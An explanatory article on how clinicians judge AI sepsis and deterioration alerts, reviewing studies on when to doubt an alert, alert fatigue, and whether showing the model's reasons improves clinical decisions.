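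A doctor has much better grounds for doubt after examining the patient and finding something specific that the model lacks, such as a soft abdomen. The CONCERN users also recognised that their own impressions were least reliable when night shifts covered unfamiliar patients, when staff were new to the job, and when changes were too gradual to notice from one day to the next. One physician described a sensible way to respond when the circle wasn't green. The doctor checks the vital signs and, if the patient's pulse has become fast in the past two hours, visits the patient and asks the nurses whether they are worried.

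### An abnormal value is normal for this patient

One of the CONCERN nurses gave the example of a fast heart rate after a heart transplant: "yeah, that's abnormal, but it is normal." A transplanted heart beats faster at rest because the operation cuts the nerves that normally slow it. The nurse was describing a limit of computers in general, since CONCERN counts how often staff record vital signs and doesn't use the heart rate itself. A physician gave the related example of a patient with infections in a rib, a shoulder and a knee at once, where no training data would include enough similar patients for a model to learn from.

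Clinicians often describe an alert as unhelpful because it was technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient's situation. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports complaints about such alerts. *Early warning score qualitative study* summarises the 2013 Philadelphia interviews, which similarly found that a children's score might not help with patients whose physiology was abnormal to begin with.

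If an abnormal reading is usual for a patient, a clinician has reason to discount that input, but the rest of the estimate may still be valid. Suppose the invented patient's resting heart rate had been about 112 for years. Removing its contribution of 0.5 would lower her log-odds from −1.28 to −1.78 and her risk from 22% to 14%, just under the alert threshold. Her doctor could then reasonably think that her usual pulse had triggered the alert. But her respiratory rate of 24 would still need an explanation, and a rise in her pulse to 130 would be a new finding.

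The clinician also has to know what is normal for the patient. In the studies covered by *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, staff said not knowing a patient's usual condition made sepsis harder to recognise, particularly if the patient couldn't speak. A nurse who has looked after the patient for three days may therefore judge this mismatch better than a more senior doctor who has just arrived.

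Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, disputed a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, says Beebe was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the leukaemia. She understood that hospital rules required a blood test unless a physician approved an exception, so she drew blood. The test was negative for sepsis. UC Davis responded that its protocols were recommended, not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician.

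The negative test doesn't show that Beebe was right to dismiss the alert before the result. Leukaemia can make blood counts abnormal without any infection, which was a reason to discount some of the alert's inputs. But it also makes serious infection more likely, which was a reason to start from a higher estimate of the risk. The case more clearly shows reliance without trust, since Beebe followed an alert she thought was wrong.

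Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, describes a more dangerous case from a few years earlier. An elderly woman arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted and Hart refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids.

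It is unclear from either account whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been correct, and Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for in response. A known condition can make the standard treatment unsafe without making the risk estimate less accurate, so a clinician in Hart's position should change the treatment and keep looking for sepsis. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement rather than superseding it.

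It is hard to know how often nurses end up in this position. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns on the issue, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The question covered staffing as well as care, so these figures don't apply to sepsis alerts alone.

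### An input records what staff did

CONCERN's inputs include how often nurses write notes, and one nurse doubted that this could predict anything. The nurse wrote one note at the end of every shift, whether or not something had happened, so the number of notes did not reflect the patient's condition. A physician recalled a yellow circle for a patient who needed frequent documentation for reasons unrelated to deterioration. The physician thought the score was wrong but was still glad of the prompt to find out what was going on.

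A few physicians approved of CONCERN because it used nurses' records. One of them had learned throughout their training to take a nurse's concern seriously. The same records can therefore raise one clinician's trust in an alert and lower another's, depending on whether they think the records reflect a nurse's worry or routine charting.

Some nurses had changed their documentation, or said they would, to make the score match their own view of the patient. One tried to enter the kinds of information that CONCERN used, but the score didn't always change, and the nurse wondered whether the entries were in the wrong boxes. Only nurses talked about this. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the nurses were used to points scores, such as one for the risk of falls, in which each entry directly changes the total. The extra entries also added to nurses' paperwork, which CONCERN's designers had wanted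 to avoid.

These entries may not make the score less accurate, because a nurse who writes more out of worry is giving the model the signal it was designed to detect. But nurses who know how the score works may send a much stronger signal than equally worried colleagues who don't, and the model was trained on records that nurses wrote without trying to influence it. The researchers didn't measure how many nurses changed their habits or how far the scores moved.

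The danger is greater when clinicians use the score to persuade somebody else. One CONCERN nurse said a red circle could serve as evidence that a patient needed intervention. If the nurse's own extra notes had turned it red, a doctor who heard the nurse's concern and then saw the circle would count that concern twice. A junior doctor in a later Australian study warned that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust recorded data over someone's intuition.

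Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). One senior nurse questioned the usefulness, rather than the accuracy, of showing length of stay, which often ranks high in lists of influential inputs. The nurse said staff already know that patients who stay longer are at greater risk of complications, and would learn more from the physiological measurements.

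Clinicians have good reason to discount an alert based on care activity when they know why the activity happened and the reason is unrelated to the patient getting worse. The invented patient's nursing notes might be frequent because the surgical unit requires hourly checks after bowel surgery. If the doctor doesn't know the reason, they should ask the nurse who wrote the notes. Distrusting every alert that uses such inputs would go too far, because the risk of death was lower in CONCERN's randomised trial, which covered 74 clinical units according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*.

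### An expected sign is absent

Clinicians in the Utah emergency department tended to reject alerts based only on vital signs, without a laboratory result. The alert originally went to the charge nurse by pager and email an hour after the patient arrived. Many clinicians expected lactate to be useful, but few patients had a result that early. In the first hour, 36% of patients with sepsis had a lactate result and 53% had a white blood cell count, compared with 3% and 22% of other patients.

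The hospital moved the alert to an hour and a half after arrival, when more results would be available, mainly because clinicians were reluctant to accept an alert without a raised white cell count. Brown and colleagues report that the model's performance hardly improved, but that trust in the alert and communication with clinicians improved substantially. They gave no measurements of trust. Over the 15 months of the study, 5.8% of the alerts were correct, and about ten a day were false.

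A missing result and a normal result should affect a clinician's judgement differently. This model's estimate used only the measurements available, so a missing white cell count neither raised nor lowered it. The clinicians who rejected these alerts may have treated a pending result as a normal one.

Even a normal result would not have ruled out sepsis. Half of the patients with sepsis had a first temperature of 37.7 °C or below, which is under the usual fever threshold of 38 °C. About a quarter of those whose white cells were counted had fewer than 9,800 per microlitre, which is within the normal range. At least three-quarters of the patients without sepsis also had temperatures of 37.7 °C or below, so the likelihood ratio for a temperature in that range is between 0.5 and 0.67. If a doctor had put the chance of sepsis at 30% without considering temperature, such a reading would lower it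 to between 18% and 22%.

If temperature is one of the model's inputs, its estimate already accounts for the absence of fever. The invented patient's temperature of 37.9 °C lowered her log-odds by 0.1, so a doctor who lowers the 22% estimate further because the patient has no fever is counting her temperature twice. A doctor has a better reason to go below the estimate when someone has checked for a sign the model can't use, such as a tender abdomen, and not found it.

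### The data are old, missing or wrong

CONCERN's users often described situations in which the record would lag behind events: an emergency, a rapidly deteriorating patient, a new admission, or a nurse with too many patients. In an emergency, staff treat the patient first and fill in the record later. The score may then be falsely low just when the patient is in most danger, so a clinician at the bedside has good reason to distrust a reassuring score.

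Old data can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose the invented patient's respiratory rate of 24 is four hours old. If a nurse counts again and gets 17, the reference rate, the model's estimate falls from 22% to about 12%. If the nurse gets 30, it rises to about 34%. Checking the time of a reading and repeating it takes a minute or two, so a clinician who suspects the data are out of date does better to measure again than to dismiss the alert.

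An accurate reading can also mislead if it was taken at an unusual moment. Euronews reports that nurses have complained about systems that flagged a bowel movement as an emergency. A second reading after the patient has rested will usually show whether the first was misleading.

Some information is missing because the system never collects it. In 2023, UC Davis Health tried the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who also worked with this device, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often led nowhere. Nurses had heard that it could help detect brain bleeds early, but Beebe objected that those vital signs change late in such a stroke, after signs the sensor couldn't detect, such as slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient. The hospital dropped the device after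 about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

The Philadelphia clinicians also said their score might not help when a child's neurological condition was getting worse. In these cases clinicians should distrust the absence of an alert, because a low estimate from a model without neurological inputs is very little reassurance about a patient whose speech has become slurred.

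### The team already knows

An alert can be correct about a patient without giving the team any new information. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff about individual sepsis alerts at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia over six weeks in late 2016. The machine learning system raised 362 alerts for patients outside intensive care. Within six hours of an alert, 180 nurses and 107 prescribers (physicians and advanced practice providers) completed a survey about it.

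| Answer within six hours | Nurses | Prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk of sepsis | 55% | 62% |
| Reported that the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

In *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the same system, staff who found an alert unhelpful said that irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about had triggered it. Those who found an alert helpful mentioned better communication within the team and more frequent monitoring.

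The abstract also reports that the model had a likelihood ratio of 13 in validation. That would raise an estimate of 7% to about 49% for someone who knew nothing else about the patient. Most of the clinicians at the bedside didn't change their estimates, perhaps because they had already taken the same findings into account. Some may have ignored a useful alert, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The results may also be biased, because only 50% of nurses and 30% of prescribers responded.

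Nurses reported benefits more often than prescribers did. The table doesn't show why, but a nurse may learn from an alert what a doctor already suspects.

*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports more recent complaints about redundancy, from a March 2022 survey of trainee doctors at Penn State's Hershey medical center. Their rule-based alert popped up whenever a doctor opened the record of an adult who met its fixed criteria, which covered signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse and fast breathing, as well as severe sepsis and septic shock. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful.

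The researchers asked 67 trainees why the alert, or the treatment guide that came with it, was unhelpful. They could choose more than one reason from a list:

- 50 (75%) said the alert appeared for patients who didn't have sepsis
- 46 (69%) said it appeared for patients already on treatment for sepsis
- 45 (67%) said it appeared too often
- 34 (51%) said it interrupted them at the wrong point in their work

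At least 29 of the trainees must have chosen both of the top two reasons, although one describes a false alert, for a patient without sepsis, and the other a correct but late alert, for a patient already on treatment. Only 92 of the 673 trainees at the hospital answered the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The percentages are based on 67 trainees and leave out the 13 who found both tools helpful, so they overstate how common each complaint was among all 80.

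An alert that only repeats what the doctor has already concluded gives no reason to doubt the model. The doctor can reasonably dismiss it once the patient is on the right treatment, but should first check whether anything has changed. An alert for a patient already on antibiotics could mean that the antibiotics aren't working.

### The alert comes too early to check

A model that predicts deterioration hours ahead will sometimes raise an alert before the patient looks ill, and at the bedside this looks the same as a false alarm. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* summarises a 2015 survey in which clinicians returned 232 questionnaires about a system's alerts. In about 80% of cases, they described the patient as medically stable before and after the alert. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care*, a 2025 review, warns that such early alerts can seem unnecessary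 and reduce trust.

Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team told the developers of TREWS early on that doctors wanted to be able to confirm an alert by looking at the patient. The version that Henry and colleagues studied therefore delayed its alerts until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, such as falling blood pressure or failing kidneys. They argue that the delay probably helped clinicians accept the system, and that doctors may reject predictions they can't yet verify.

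Both TREWS and the Utah alert delayed their warnings so that clinicians would have something to check. The Utah alert waited a fixed half hour, but many patients still had no laboratory results by then. TREWS waited for signs of organ dysfunction, which guaranteed that clinicians had a finding to check but could take much longer. Because organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis, an alert that waits for it may arrive when the patient already has the condition it was meant to predict.

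Neither team compared outcomes for patients with and without the delay. TREWS also had better training and more contact between developers and staff than most systems, so we can't attribute its high response rate to the delay alone. The half-hour delay in Utah may have done little harm, since clinicians had tended to reject the earlier alerts.

The TREWS users said that evidence from clinical trials might persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, as might the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis. Several also worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when the doctor disagreed, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

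An early alert is supposed to come before visible signs, so their absence is weak evidence against it. A better guide is the model's past performance on patients nobody yet suspected were ill. The first Epic sepsis model did no better than chance at that stage, so its users had good reason to distrust an alert they couldn't check. The updated version did much better, so the same distrust would be harder to justify. With either version, repeating the vital signs in an hour carries little risk, while treating a disease nobody can find may do harm.

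### Two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues tested how clinicians react when two explanation methods produce different lists for the same patient. Between February and July 2024, they showed 14 clinicians a prototype of a model that warns up to eight hours earlier than a points-based early-warning score. Half of the participants had more than 20 years' experience. Most had used decision-support tools, but none driven by AI.

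Participants saw two real patients, each with two lists of the three main inputs. For one patient, one list had the vital sign that later triggered the score's alert at the top, and the other left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign that triggered the alert but ranked it differently.

The clinicians were mostly untroubled by the disagreement. They said they would examine the patient whichever list they saw, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. A senior nurse said that a warning always deserved attention, even with a poor explanation, because staff were responsible for finding out what was wrong.

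Clinicians preferred explanations that matched their own reasoning. A neonatal doctor favoured one of the lists because it fitted their existing view of the patient. Three participants thought ambiguous items could confuse people, and a senior doctor said that information out of context might leave them less certain. Disagreement between the lists also prompted some useful scepticism, as clinicians examined the contents of each list more closely.

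Every prediction in these scenarios was correct, so the clinicians' tolerance of conflicting explanations shows little about whether they would spot a wrong alert. They never had to decide whether the conflict was a sign of a false alert. They were also looking at a prototype during an online interview, with no other patients waiting. The researchers call for studies in which the prediction conflicts with the clinician's view.

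Two lists that disagree may both describe the same model correctly, so their disagreement is still a poor reason to reject the estimate. But when lists disagree, clinicians should not use the order of the items to choose a diagnosis. If one list puts the invented patient's breathing first and another puts her pulse first, her doctor should consider causes that would explain both.

### Repeated mismatches and alert fatigue

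A clinician can learn little about a system from one false alert, but a lot from a long run of them. Suppose one alert in five is correct, as at Stanford. A clinician would see ten false alerts in a row about 11% of the time by chance, and 20 in a row about 1% of the time. If only one alert in ten is correct, a run of 20 false ones would happen about 12% of the time. So a nurse who was told to expect one correct alert in five, and has seen 20 false ones in a row, has good reason to think the system isn't performing as promised on that ward.

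This calculation only works if the alerts are for different patients. Twenty alerts for one patient with a transplanted heart are the same mismatch repeated. They show that the system handles that patient badly, and perhaps others with transplants, but they are almost no evidence of how it performs for everyone else.

Most participants in the Australian study (11 of 14) said their trust would depend on experience, including how consistently the tool performed and what happened to the patients. They warned that too many false positives would destroy that trust. Too many false positives often lead to alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to all alerts because so many have been unhelpful. At Penn State, 50 of the 80 trainees said excessive alerts caused alert fatigue.

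The Penn State alert came back each time a doctor opened the record, and 36 of the 80 trainees didn't know how to suppress it. Another 27 reported that nurses also contacted them about the same alerts. Of the 67 critics, 59 agreed with a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. TREWS users remembered similar repetition from the rule-based alert that TREWS replaced. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the older alert kept prompting for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the patient's record, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

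Alert fatigue depends on how much work each alert creates as well as how accurate the alerts are. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. If that is right, the alerts were far more accurate than those from most systems in published tests. But hospital policy required bedside staff to assess every one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

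Staff may eventually stop responding to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's errors.

Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts for a time, but muting can hide the alerts that matter. When Tuttle and colleagues included muting in their hour-by-hour test of the updated Epic model, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have false alerts early in their stay, and muting those also silences later alerts, when sepsis is near. A nurse who has stopped paying attention to a patient's alerts can miss the important one in the same way. Several false alerts on Monday are a fair reason to report the system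 to the people who run it, but not to ignore an alert on Tuesday if the patient's breathing has changed since.

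## Whether showing the reasons improves decisions

A list of the inputs that most influenced an alert could help clinicians act on the alerts that deserve a response and dismiss the others. It could also make every alert more convincing, including the false ones. Many clinicians have asked for such lists, but that isn't evidence of which effect the lists have. To find out, researchers have to check whether clinicians' decisions were right, as well as whether they liked or followed the advice.

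### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Clinicians can trust a system more, or rely on it more, without making better decisions. Suppose two equally skilled groups of clinicians initially disagree with a model in 30 cases. The model is right in 20 and the clinicians are right in 10. One group sees only the model's predictions, while the other also sees explanations.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
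|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Switched when the model was wrong | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 8 | 7 |
| Correct decisions in the end | 18 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

With explanations, the clinicians switched to the advice 23 times instead of 16, but made one fewer correct decision. They failed to follow advice that was better than their own judgement (under-reliance) in 5 cases, down from 8, but followed advice that was worse (over-reliance) in 8 cases, up from 4.

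The result also depends on how often the model is right, and most alerts on a ward are false. Suppose clinicians think 100 patients are stable, the system sends an alert for each of them, and 20 go on to deteriorate. If the clinicians switched at the same rates as in the table, explanations would lead them to respond to 15 of the 20 who deteriorate instead of 12, and to 64 of the 80 who don't instead of 32. They would catch three more patients but also make 32 more needless responses. That is probably worth it if the response is a quick look at the patient, but not if it is a course of antibiotics.

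When the advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the invented patient's doctor puts her risk at 15%, sees the model's estimate of 22% and settles on 20%, the weight given to the model is 5/7, or about 0.7. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the model and 1 if the doctor had adopted its estimate. The weight doesn't depend on whether the patient later deteriorates, so it can't show whether the doctor was right to revise the estimate.

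### Adding reasons to a prediction

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the largest experiment to compare predictions with and without explanations, and published it in JAMA in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

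After two cases without a model, the clinicians saw up to six more with a model's rating of how likely each diagnosis was. For three of the six cases, the ratings came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One of these rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray behind the rating.

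Two smaller studies showed the same clinicians the same cases in three stages. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with that estimate plus an explanation that matched parts of the image to similar parts of the model's training images.

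He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses in 40 cases. They measured error as the difference between each clinician's dose and the dose a panel of three specialists recommended. The explanation listed the items that most influenced the suggested dose, such as earlier blood glucose readings, so of the three explanations it is the closest to the list shown with an alert.

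| Task and measure | Clinician alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard models: accuracy | 73% | 76% | 77% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models: accuracy | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| Gestational age: average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose: average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

Results were slightly better with explanations in every row, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. Together they are tentative evidence of a modest benefit. The two smaller studies support this only weakly, because participants always saw the explanations last, after working through the cases twice. The Michigan team avoided this problem by randomly assigning clinicians to see explanations or not.

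The gestational-age model was also much more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 9.4 days, so they would have done best by copying it. Anything that moved them towards the model's estimates would have reduced their error, even if the explanations had not helped them tell its good estimates from its bad ones. A ward doctor can't safely follow every alert in the same way.

### Confidence and differences between clinicians

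Explanations have affected confidence more consistently than decisions. In the insulin study, clinicians' average confidence in their own doses rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 with the suggested dose and 8.5 with the explanation. The sonographers' confidence also rose a little at each stage, but their agreement with the model barely changed when they saw explanations (70% before and 73% after). Their stated trust in the model fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, though this may be due to chance.

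*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar pattern among 24 intensive-care clinicians. They thought aloud while deciding how to treat real past cases of sepsis, with advice from the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their decisions and led them to find the model more useful, but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it.

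In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), adding a list of important inputs to a recommendation did not increase its influence on 86 intensive-care doctors. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how much the explanations influenced them. So although some clinicians have rated ranked lists above counterfactuals and rules, such a preference is little evidence that an explanation improves their decisions.

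Extra confidence may lead a doctor to treat the patient sooner if the diagnosis is correct, but to stop looking for the right one if the diagnosis is wrong.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In the gestational-age study, error with explanations was lower for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and higher for four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

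Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit from the explanations. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful did tend to have improved, which conflicts with the findings from the intensive-care doctors' ratings. With only ten participants, some of the variation between them is probably due to chance, but a hospital shouldn't assume that explanations help every clinician just because they help on average.

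In the insulin study, the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years' experience, were significantly more accurate with the full system than alone. The four senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. This fits the Duke physicians' view that Sepsis Watch would suit trainees better than themselves, but groups of four are too small to confirm it.

### When the advice or the reasons are wrong

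The main worry about explanations is that plausible reasons make a wrong alert persuasive. Suppose a patient is breathing fast because she is in pain, and a sepsis model raises a false alert, listing her respiratory rate and heart rate as the reasons. Both readings are accurate and fit sepsis, so the list looks just as convincing as it would for a patient with sepsis from a leaking bowel join. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

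Developers can increase this risk by making explanations more sensible. He and colleagues added rules that brought their lists closer to accepted medical knowledge, and the share of items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules changed only the explanation, not how the model calculated doses. If the model had relied on something medically absurd, such a list might have hidden it from clinicians.

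Supporters of explanations reply that a strange item on the list can help users notice when the model is wrong. The Michigan study tested this directly. Some heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Clinicians still did much worse with these models than on their own, whether or not they saw the heatmaps.

With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 percentage points more accurate, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The biased predictions alone had lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations may therefore have had no effect, lowered accuracy slightly further, or restored more than half of what was lost. I would conclude only that these heatmaps did not reliably expose a bad model, since other explanations might still do so.

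Heatmaps are also hard to read. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a bone has to work out that the model may be responding to age. A ranked list would show "age 82" at the top, which is easier to question.

He and colleagues tested the opposite combination, unchanged advice with nonsensical reasons. In ten cases they shuffled the items and their contributions without warning the clinicians. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior clinicians. The researchers took this as evidence that poor explanations are harmful. But the suggested doses were as good as before, so a clinician who noticed the absurd reasons and moved away from the suggested dose could have scored worse for being careful. The score also combined accuracy with confidence,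 so the results don't separate out how much worse the doses themselves became.

Neither experiment reproduces the false alert for the patient in pain, where the advice is wrong but the reasons are true and plausible. The study by Rahman and colleagues doesn't either, because it showed clinicians only correct predictions. An explanation can't expose this kind of error, because none of the listed reasons is wrong. It can help a nurse or doctor catch an error that comes from an old respiratory rate, a mistyped temperature or a lactate order that the doctor placed as a routine precaution, but only if they notice the item and check it.

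### Whether clinicians look at the reasons

Researchers at Imperial College London used eye-tracking glasses to find out where physicians look when an AI system's advice is dangerous. In a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation from an invented AI system, and could then change their doses. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, in which the doses were far too high or too low.

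*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system had been about to give the doses automatically. The figure was 92% when those who asked for a senior opinion were included. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of that may be under-reliance on the system, though doctors can reasonably disagree about a safe dose. The "nurse" used a script to argue for some of the unsafe recommendations, and changed a physician's mind only 5% of the time.

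Explanations probably had little to do with the high rejection rate. The screen showed four at once: the predicted change in the risk of death, how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, similar cases from the training data, and the five most important inputs. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 physicians whose glasses gave usable data. They fixed their eyes on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation rather than the explanations.

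Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient and the doses were extreme. Every physician saw the explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how many unsafe recommendations they would have caught without explanations.

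The physicians' attention didn't match their ratings of usefulness. They rated the similar training cases 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general, yet these cases drew the most attention of the four explanations after adjusting for size on the screen. The list of important inputs drew the least. Physicians may look at an explanation for longer because it confuses them, so tracking their gaze can't replace checking whether their decisions were right.

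*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with more encouraging results. In it, 56 medical students and doctors decided whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was right in 18 of the 24 cases. Half of the participants could open a card naming the part of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for there. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heatmap.

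When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card available moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. They correctly rejected the wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.2%. Each group had 28 people who each received six wrong recommendations, so the difference is about nine decisions out of 168. Han and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the card, participants followed the wrong advice more than 40% of the time.

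The Imperial physicians caught far more of the bad advice than these participants did, but the tasks differed in difficulty. The unsafe doses in the Imperial simulation were extreme, while Han and colleagues designed their wrong X-ray advice to be plausible enough to need checking. A false alert for the invented patient would be more like the X-ray advice, because her fast pulse and breathing make it believable.

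The card may have worked because it prompted people to recheck the evidence. An alert's list of reasons could do the same if a nurse who reads "respiratory rate 24" counts the patient's breaths again. This is a guess, because the X-ray was on the same screen as the advice, whereas the nurse would have to walk down the corridor to the patient.

### Following part of the advice

Clinicians' decisions often fall somewhere between their own answer and the model's, but counting switches, as in the example at the start, treats every decision as a choice between the two. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, some clinicians ignored the AI Clinician throughout, and others accepted at least part of its advice every time. A third group decided case by case whether to accept or override the advice. A fourth group negotiated, for example by following one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying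 another.

The same research group later tested whether such partial reliance improves decisions (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*). They recruited 228 US critical-care physicians, who each treated four to six difficult cases, one of them without advice. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice from a model that did well on sepsis overall but worse on complex cases.

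| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice of vasopressor. These similar plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further from the advice. A researcher who recorded only whether the physicians accepted the recommendation would have counted those decisions as rejections.

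They still over-relied on the advice to some extent, adopting the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. The improvement over no advice, from 47.1% to 56.3%, was not statistically significant. The only clear difference between groups was that a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid.

The experiment compared kinds of advice, not explanations, but it gives reason not to assume that more information helps. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the reasoning to them. Instead, some physicians were frustrated when the model rated conflicting options about equally. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. An alert can prompt similar rethinking, as it did for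 the Duke physicians who watched patients more closely even though they distrusted the prediction.

### How far the results carry over to alerts

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that results for one role of AI shouldn't be expected to hold for another. In most experiments, a clinician reviews a case, sees the advice and makes a decision that matches the model's task. An alert arrives while the clinician is busy with something else, and it usually calls for a check rather than a final answer. The paper also points out that a wrong diagnosis from a model might still prompt a useful test, a benefit that an experiment ending with the diagnosis would miss.

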